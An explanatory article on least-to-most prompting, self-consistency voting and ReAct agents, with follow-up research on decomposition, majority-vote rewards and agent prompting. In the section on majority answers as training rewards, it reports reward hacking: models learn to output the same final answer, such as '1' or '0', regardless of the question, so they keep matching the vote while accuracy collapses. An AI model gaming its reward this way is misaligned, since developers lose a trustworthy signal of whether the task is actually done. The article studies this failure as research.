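# ReAct, self-consistency and least-to-most prompting: three ICLR 2023 papers on language model reasoning and agents

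## Chain-of-thought prompting, and least-to-most prompting for harder problems

Least-to-most prompting, self-consistency and ReAct are three methods for improving a language model's reasoning, or getting it to act usefully, without retraining it. Researchers at Google published all three in 2022, working with colleagues at Princeton University on ReAct, and presented them in 2023 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Each method builds on an earlier technique, chain-of-thought prompting, and addresses a different weakness in it.

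### Prompts, exemplars and chains of thought

A language model continues a given text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To have the model do a particular task, a user can write a prompt that contains a few solved examples, called exemplars, followed by an unsolved case. A large model will often follow the pattern and solve the new case. The model itself doesn't change, and a different task needs only a different prompt.

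Exemplars that show only questions and answers work poorly on problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that it helps to include the working in the exemplars. In one exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary exemplar would give only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary exemplar, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought exemplar, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

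Wei and colleagues wrote eight such exemplars by hand and tried them on five families of models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. On single-step problems, accuracy rose very little and sometimes fell. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

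Two control experiments suggest that chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy because the model writes out the steps before it answers. In one, the model produced a row of dots instead of reasoning, as many as the equation had characters. This gave it extra tokens to compute with but no written steps to use, and accuracy stayed about the same as without a chain of thought. In the other, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and accuracy again improved by almost nothing.

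These experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the next token the model rates most probable, so the same prompt yields the same chain of thought each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs differ in their wording and sometimes in their answers. Greedy decoding gives the model only one attempt, and an early mistake can make the rest of the chain wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) responded in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* with self-consistency, which samples many chains and takes a majority vote over their answers.

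A chain of thought can also draw only on the knowledge already in the model. Yao and Cao (2022), in *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog, described this as a lack of grounding in the external world, which limits the model's ability to update its knowledge. One remedy is to give the model a tool, typically something like a document search. The survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) defines a tool as an external module whose output is added to the text the model is working from. An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends. In the paper the blog post is named after, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built agents that alternate written reasoning with actions.

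Least-to-most prompting deals with problems that are harder than the exemplars in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schaerli and colleagues, 2022) first appeared as a preprint on 21 May 2022, two months after self-consistency and several months before ReAct (6 October). Denny Zhou, Jason Wei and Xuezhi Wang co-wrote the papers on chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and least-to-most prompting.

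ICLR 2023 took place in Kigali, Rwanda, from 1 to 5 May. The conference accepted least-to-most prompting and self-consistency as ordinary posters, with virtual presentations. ReAct had a talk on 3 May and then a poster in *Poster Session 6*, where it is listed as a "top 5% paper". According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, 91 of the 1,575 accepted papers had that label.

### Where chains of thought break down

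A model prompted with worked examples tends to fail when the new question is longer or harder than the examples. In one toy task, the model must join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". Wang and colleagues gave PaLM and GPT-3 examples with two words each, a length at which both models could already score perfectly. On four-word lists, with greedy decoding, PaLM scored only 65.8%, and code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 variant that OpenAI had trained on program code as well as prose, scored 70.4%.

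The failure matters because people most want help with problems they cannot already solve. If the exemplars must be as hard as the question, someone must first solve problems of that difficulty by hand. Zhou and colleagues wanted to use easy exemplars to solve hard questions. They took their method's name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a graded series of prompts.

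### Decomposition, then solving in order

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the decomposition stage, the prompt contains examples of problems split into simpler ones, followed by the new question, and the model writes a list of subproblems. In the solving stage, the prompt contains examples of solved subproblems, followed by the first subproblem from the list. After the model answers it, the system appends the answer and the next subproblem to the prompt, and repeats this until the model has answered the original question, which is last on the list.

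The first stage turns a question *q* into a list *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, where *q*ₙ is *q* itself. The second stage produces each answer *a*ᵢ from the exemplars, the earlier pairs (*q*₁, *a*₁), …, (*q*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁) and the current subproblem *q*ᵢ. This procedure takes one model call for the split and one for each subproblem, while chain-of-thought prompting takes only one call.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the last-letter task to the model with the list "think, machine, learning". Decomposition turns it into a series of growing lists: "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. The solving exemplars begin with the two-word list. The last letter of "think" is "k" and the last letter of "machine" is "e", which together make "ke". The exemplar for the full list reuses this answer and adds "g", the last letter of "learning", to get "keg".

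A chain-of-thought exemplar for the same list would pick out "k", "e" and "g" and join all three at the end. The difference seems trivial with three words, but with twelve the model has to collect twelve letters and join them all at once, which is a larger step than any in its exemplars. Least-to-most prompting only ever adds one letter to a string the model has already written. The twelfth step is therefore hardly harder than the third, and the exemplars include that kind of step.

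### Results with code-davinci-002

Zhou and colleagues ran their main comparisons on code-davinci-002, a 2022 model, so the gap between the two columns is now more informative than the scores themselves.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |
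| GSM8K, two steps | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.07% | 45.23% |

On the last-letter task, accuracy falls with both methods as the lists grow, but it falls much faster with chain-of-thought prompting. Least-to-most prompting still fails on about a quarter of twelve-word lists. Most of its mistakes are copying errors, such as a dropped letter. Each answer is used to build the next, so a letter dropped early is also missing from the final answer.

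SCAN is a benchmark of artificial commands that a system must translate into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. In the length split, the test examples have longer action sequences than the training examples, so a system cannot succeed by memorising patterns of one length. Chain-of-thought prompting did about as well on this split as exemplars that gave only the answers, while least-to-most prompting came close to a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues report that least-to-most prompting also reached at least 99% on every other split. It used 14 exemplars, whereas the specialised systems that had previously solved SCAN trained on more than 15,000 examples.

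In the SCAN experiment, the exemplars used a Python-like shorthand for repeated actions, which a script expanded afterwards, so the model never had to write out the longest sequences in full. This does not explain the gap between the methods, because the chain-of-thought baseline used the same shorthand. The near-perfect score also depended on the model, as least-to-most prompting got 76% with the closely related text-davinci-002.

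On GSM8K the advantage almost disappears. The gain is 1.5 percentage points, or about twenty of the 1,319 test problems, and a different exemplar could plausibly erase it. Accuracy rose six points on problems of five or more steps but fell two points on two-step problems. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a method designed for questions harder than its exemplars, since the single exemplar in the prompt was a two-step problem.

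That single exemplar is also a reason to be cautious about the overall figure. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages, so the model wrote its subproblems and solved them in one pass, though they expected separate prompts to do better. Wang and colleagues measured 60.1% for the same model with the eight exemplars from the original chain-of-thought paper, so Zhou and colleagues' baseline was not artificially weak.

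### Why the gains differ so much

Splitting a word list is mechanical, since the model only has to remove the last word and repeat. SCAN commands are nearly as easy to split, at words like "after" and "thrice". A few exemplars are enough for the model to apply the word-list rule to a list of any length, and the decomposition stage rarely fails.

Word problems have no such rule. In one example from the paper, Amy needs 4 minutes to climb a water slide and 1 minute to come down, and the problem is to find how many times she can slide before it closes in 15 minutes. The useful subproblem is how long one trip takes, but one has to understand the situation to see this because the wording doesn't point to it. On numerical questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought by a much wider margin than on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues attribute this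 to most DROP questions being trivial to split.

An analysis of the failures supports the same conclusion. The model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had got wrong once someone gave it a correct decomposition, so its difficulty was usually in finding the steps rather than doing the arithmetic within them. This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because a correct decomposition is already most of the solution to a word problem. It shows which quantities to work out and in what order, leaving only the arithmetic.

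The ability to break problems into subproblems did not carry over between subjects. A prompt that shows how to break up math word problems does not teach the model to break up a common-sense question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, where the helpful subproblems are when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Someone therefore has to write new decomposition exemplars for each domain, which offsets some of the human effort that least-to-most prompting saves on writing hard exemplars.

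Another limit of least-to-most prompting is that the model lists all the subproblems before solving any of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this works poorly when the next step depends on the result of the previous one, and recommends generating subproblems during the reasoning instead.

### Explicit decomposition and reasoning models

Least-to-most prompting predates reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models split problems into parts without any exemplars. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, decomposes problems systematically and achieved near-perfect scores on a Dutch school-leaving mathematics exam. Another survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), calls least-to-most prompting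 explicit decomposition and chain of thought implicit decomposition. Training has improved implicit decomposition enough that users seldom need to supply an explicit one for an ordinary mathematics problem.

Decomposition can still help in some cases. *D-CORE* (2026) describes an example with Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on a benchmark of tasks that require several calls to software tools. Given the whole request, the model used 1,616 tokens for reasoning. The researchers then had it split the request into three subtasks, which they fed back by hand one at a time. This took 799 reasoning tokens in total, and the combined results were correct. This is one example with a small model, and the paper concedes that splitting does not always work. To address this, the researchers refine the decompositions with exemplars and known correct answers, then use them to train the model. *Adaptive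 Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses decomposition in training, where one model learns to write sub-questions that guide another model's reasoning.

Splitting a problem well used to be the bottleneck, but it has become easier for large models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) includes a manual check of 120 machine-written decompositions of questions that require several facts in sequence. It finds that strong open models produce usable decompositions in most cases, though weaker models are less dependable. Even a good decomposition has limited value on such questions, because asking about a fact separately does not help a model that lacks it, although it makes the model more likely to respond that it doesn't know.

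## Self-consistency: sampling many answers and taking a vote

Self-consistency guards against slips, such as the dropped letters in least-to-most prompting, by having the model attempt the whole problem many times and taking the most common answer. Wang and colleagues expected this to work because a hard problem often has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. If so, the most common answer is more likely to be right than the answer from a single attempt.

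### The voting procedure

Self-consistency uses the same prompt as chain-of-thought prompting. The system samples *m* chains of thought, extracts the final answer *a*ᵢ from each, discards the reasoning and returns the answer with the most votes:

*â* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

The term 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) equals 1 if sample *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. Summing it over all *m* samples gives the number of votes for *a*, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes.

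In one test question, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he travelled between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain worked out 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both chains count as votes for 25, even though their steps differ.

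Counting votes works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Essays or summaries would almost never match word for word, so each would get a single vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to judge whether two responses agree.

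Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, did not improve PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K. It scored 74.1% with weighted votes and 74.4% with a plain count. The weights made little difference because the model assigned its chains similar probabilities.

### Results on the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, voting improved all the models they tried, including these four:

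| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |

UL2, the weakest model, gained the fewest points from voting. A vote can only select an answer that the model produces, and UL2 seldom produced the right one. On the last-letter task with four words, it scored 0% with and without voting.

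Voting also helped on some tasks where writing out the reasoning had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly and 81.0% with a single chain of thought. Voting over sampled chains raised the score to 88.4%.

The benefit depends on variety in the reasoning as well as the number of votes. In a test on LaMDA, Wang and colleagues put the exemplars in 40 random orders, used greedy decoding for each and took a vote. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while a vote over 40 sampled chains reached 27.7%.

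Generating 40 samples takes roughly 40 times as much computation as generating one. Accuracy levels off quickly as the number of samples grows, so Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10, which give most of the gain.

### When the most common answer is wrong

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. A vote over many samples therefore returns the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these errors from chance errors, where a small set of samples happens to favour a less probable answer. Drawing more samples corrects only the chance errors.

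The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets fewer than half of the total. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives the correct answer, 18, three times. If the other five answers are 12, 15, 20, 24 and 36, each gets one vote and 18 wins. If four of the five are 20, 20 wins by four votes to three. The model was right three times out of eight in both cases, and the outcome depended on how many of its wrong answers were the same.

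Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

In the first case above, every *n*ₐ is 1, so the index is 0. In the second, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

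### Coinciding errors in reasoning models

Self-consistency dates from before reasoning models, so it was unclear whether reasoning models' errors would scatter the way earlier models' errors do. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning switched on or off while its parameters stay the same. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one wouldn't settle the question, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

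Errors coincided more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons, and the collision index rose by a median of 0.133. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Errors are more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions, since even errors spread evenly over three wrong options would coincide a third of the time.

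The individual comparisons are imprecise, and the confidence interval includes zero in four of the ten. The evidence comes mainly from their consistent direction. Reasoning also leaves fewer errors, probably on harder problems, which complicates the comparisons. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and found the same direction in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

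This alone would make voting less useful for reasoning models, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems where coinciding errors can affect the vote. When most samples are correct, the correct answer wins even if all the errors coincide. On average, 36.9% of problems had three or fewer correct samples out of eight with reasoning off, compared with 13.6% with it on.

The two effects roughly cancel. In all, Althoubi tested four models with reasoning and four without, if each Qwen3 mode counts separately. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning group and 3.5 for the other. But the reasoning group had far fewer errors left to correct, and voting cut errors by about a quarter in both groups.

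### Very hard and nearly solved benchmarks

Voting can raise a model's average score on hard questions while lowering its accuracy on most of them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without reasoning training on GPQA Diamond, comparing single samples with votes over 64 samples. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

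These results are compatible because voting pushes accuracy on each problem towards 0% or 100%. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote is almost never right, so accuracy falls by about 30 points compared with a single sample. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large vote is almost always right, and accuracy rises by about 60 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many smaller losses. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses for the two models were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

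Bahuguna's percentages therefore roughly measure the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. They don't show that voting is a bad way to get the highest average score. The Llama result is also weak evidence about capable models, since guessing would score 25%.

Voting has little left to correct on easy benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tried up to 20 samples with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of the 250 tested. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples. Loo had another model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer, rather than simply counting votes.

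### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that agree with the winning answer is also a possible measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and proposed using low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

Agreement among samples is a weaker sign of accuracy on harder questions. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed on a GPQA Diamond answer, Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B only 28.6%. Llama was slightly more accurate when its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. In that study, 60% of the errors occurred with at least 80% agreement across reworded versions of the question.

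Agreement can still help rank answers. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, Althoubi measured how often a correct answer had higher agreement than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.742 on GPQA Diamond; chance would give 0.5. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by signals of confidence, across eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

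High agreement is evidence that an answer is correct only when the model's errors tend to scatter across different answers. Treating 80% agreement as a level of confidence requires checking it against questions of the same kind with known answers. Agreement is more dependable as a way to save money by sampling less. Bahuguna tested a rule that stopped after eight samples if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise used 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of always using 64, and it needed only 63% as many samples.

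### Majority answers as a training reward

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers, rewarding the model when it gets one right. When no answers are supplied, a majority vote can take their place. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched it and 0 to the rest, then updated the model and repeated the process.

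They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the questions from AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Training on one mathematics benchmark also improved its scores on others, so it had done more than settle on answers to particular questions. Training the same way on GPQA Diamond lowered its score there slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

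The AIME result is surprising because the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards. If all eight samples are wrong and the most common answer appears twice, two samples wrongly receive a reward, but the other six correctly receive none. Early in training, 92% of the rewards were correct by this measure. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the majority answer is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

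*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a fuller account. Each training step combines the adjustments from many problems and applies them to the same parameters. Less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on a given problem comes from that problem's own adjustment. The adjustments from wrong majority answers point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct majority answers point in a shared direction.

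To test this, they started from correct rewards and reversed about 20% of them. Reversing them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length turned the update sharply away from the correct direction.

Rewarding the model for matching known correct answers still worked better than rewarding it for matching the majority answer. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with correct answers.

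Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer at first worked about as well as rewarding it for matching known answers. With longer training on one large set of competition problems, however, accuracy on separate test questions peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Majority rewards allow it because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority.

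Other researchers have seen the same failure. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to almost everything. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics question, and received the full reward both times.

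Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This still requires some known answers, though far fewer than ordinary training.

### Voting on each step of a long task

Voting can also make long chains of small steps more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading reasoning models could reliably solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks.

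Their system used OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model to generate one move at a time. Each call included the current position and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model returned the next move and the new position. This resembles the solving stage of least-to-most prompting, with a vote to catch errors before they reach the next step. Single moves are also easy to match, whereas two complete million-move solutions would hardly ever be identical.

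The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a single attempt at each step would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. A lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, so one mistake would still be likely. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

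The system completed the puzzle without an error. The calculation assumes that the right move is more probable than any wrong one at every step, and a single exception could ruin the solution no matter how many votes the system collected. Some steps had unusually high error rates, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format, which often indicated that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

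The experiment tested whether a model can carry out a known procedure, since the prompt supplied the strategy and the researchers had chosen the steps. An ordinary computer program can easily solve the same puzzle. For most practical tasks, someone would first have to find steps this small and easy to check. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models proposed the decomposition and voted on it, but they leave open which important problems can be split so finely.

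## ReAct: alternating written reasoning with actions

ReAct (from "reason" and "act") lets a model look something up or try something out partway through its reasoning and use the result in later steps. This can give the model facts that it lacks, which neither decomposition nor voting does.

### Thoughts, actions and observations

At each step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far. The agent chooses an action from a set *A* of commands that its environment accepts, such as "open fridge 1" in a household game. The environment carries out the command and returns an observation, which is added to the context for the next step.

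Yao and colleagues enlarged the agent's choices from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. The agent can now either give a command or write a piece of free text, which they call a thought. A thought *â*ₜ has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only extends the context:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

A thought can still affect later steps, because the model reads it when choosing them. The model might use a thought to split up the task, pick out a fact from the last observation or change its plan after a failed search.

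Since *L* is unlimited, an agent trained from scratch would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used a large language model, which can already write sensible text, and left its parameters unchanged. Its prompt contains example records of people solving similar tasks, including their thoughts, actions and the resulting observations.

How often the model writes a thought depends on the task. In the prompt examples for question answering, a thought comes before every action. Household and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, most of them routine, so their examples include only occasional thoughts, and the model decides when to write one.

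### A worked example

To answer questions, the agent used Wikipedia through three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the page with a given title, or a list of similar titles if no such page existed. "Lookup" returned the page's next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

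One exemplar has a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The answer is the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area, then its elevation range | search[Colorado orogeny] | A description that doesn't mention the eastern sector |
| 2 | Look for the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
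| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | Try the one in the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | This answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

People wrote this trace as a demonstration in the prompt for the model to imitate, so it isn't evidence of what the model can do. It does show why the order of thinking and acting matters. Least-to-most prompting would have to list the subproblems at the start, but the name "High Plains" first appears in step 2, and the need for step 4 only becomes clear when step 3 fails.

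### Question answering and fact checking

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a benchmark in which a system must use Wikipedia to label claims as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. To compare ReAct with simpler methods, they removed the thoughts from its exemplars to make an acting-only prompt, and removed the actions and observations to make a chain-of-thought prompt.

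| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best trained system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

ReAct beat acting without written reasoning by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting without Wikipedia access, it scored lower on HotpotQA but higher on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail that the model is unlikely to have memorized.

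To find out why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and for none of ReAct's. They also appeared in 14% of the chain-of-thought attempts that reached the right answer, compared with 6% for ReAct.

Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures but only 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. The agent often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was the cause. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, so the weak tools probably lowered ReAct's score. In most of the remaining failures, the answer was right but didn't match the benchmark's wording.

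Since chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct fail in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined ReAct with self-consistency, using two rules for switching:

- Start with ReAct, and switch to self-consistency if the agent has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER.
- Start with self-consistency, and switch to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half of the votes.

The first rule worked better on HotpotQA and the second on FEVER. With only three to five samples, the combinations matched self-consistency with 21. But the better combination beat self-consistency alone by just 1.7 points on HotpotQA. The second rule also treats agreement as a sign of knowledge, so the agent never consults Wikipedia when most of the samples share the same mistake.

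### Training smaller models on ReAct traces

Smaller models had trouble learning the ReAct format from a few examples. With PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then collected 3,000 traces in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them.

After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods. PaLM-8B trained on ReAct traces beat every prompting method on PaLM-62B, and the trained PaLM-62B beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Training on direct answers or chains of thought helped much less. Yao and colleagues argue that those examples mostly teach a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, while ReAct traces teach it how to find facts, which also works for new questions.

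### Household tasks and shopping

ALFWorld is a text game set in simulated homes. The agent might have to find an apple, heat it and put it in a bin, and a game can have more than 50 locations to search. For each of six task types, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solutions and made six prompts, each containing two of those solutions. They tested the agent on 134 new games, using all six prompts for each game's task type.

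ReAct completed 71% of the games with its best prompt and 57% on average. The best acting-only prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, a system trained on about 100,000 expert solutions for each type of task, reached 37% in the best of its eight runs.

The paper's headline gain of 34 percentage points compares ReAct's best run (71%) with BUTLER's (37%). Identifying the best prompt also relied on results from the test games, whereas a user would have to choose a prompt in advance. ReAct's average was still 20 points above BUTLER's best run, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best result of either rival. A footnote mentions a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER, but Yao and colleagues left it out because it was trained on all the task types together.

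In another version of the prompt, the agent could use its thoughts only to break down the current goal and state the subgoal it was working on, not to work out when a subgoal was finished, which one came next or where an object was likely to be. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, which suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, not just their presence.

WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical task is to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. With one example in the prompt, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, compared with 30.1% for acting without written reasoning and 29.1% for a system trained on human purchases. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, and they explored more products and reworded their searches more often.

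Using ReAct, GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld, at 78.4%, but lower on FEVER and WebShop, according to the paper's code page, *ReAct Prompting*.

### Do the thoughts explain the gains?

An agent that writes sensible thoughts and then succeeds may not have succeeded because of them. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the ALFWorld exemplars and measuring the effect on four newer models. The same researchers published an expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which gives these success rates:

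| Model | Acting only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Uninformative thoughts | Exemplars of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4, older version | not given | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, newer version | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 6.6% |

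In one change, Bhambri and colleagues gathered all the thoughts in an exemplar into a single plan at the start. Success rose for three of the four original models and for the newer GPT-4. This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need to alternate thoughts with actions in ALFWorld, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless, since the model still writes a plan before it acts. They note that planning everything in advance is possible because nothing in an ALFWorld home changes unless the agent changes it.

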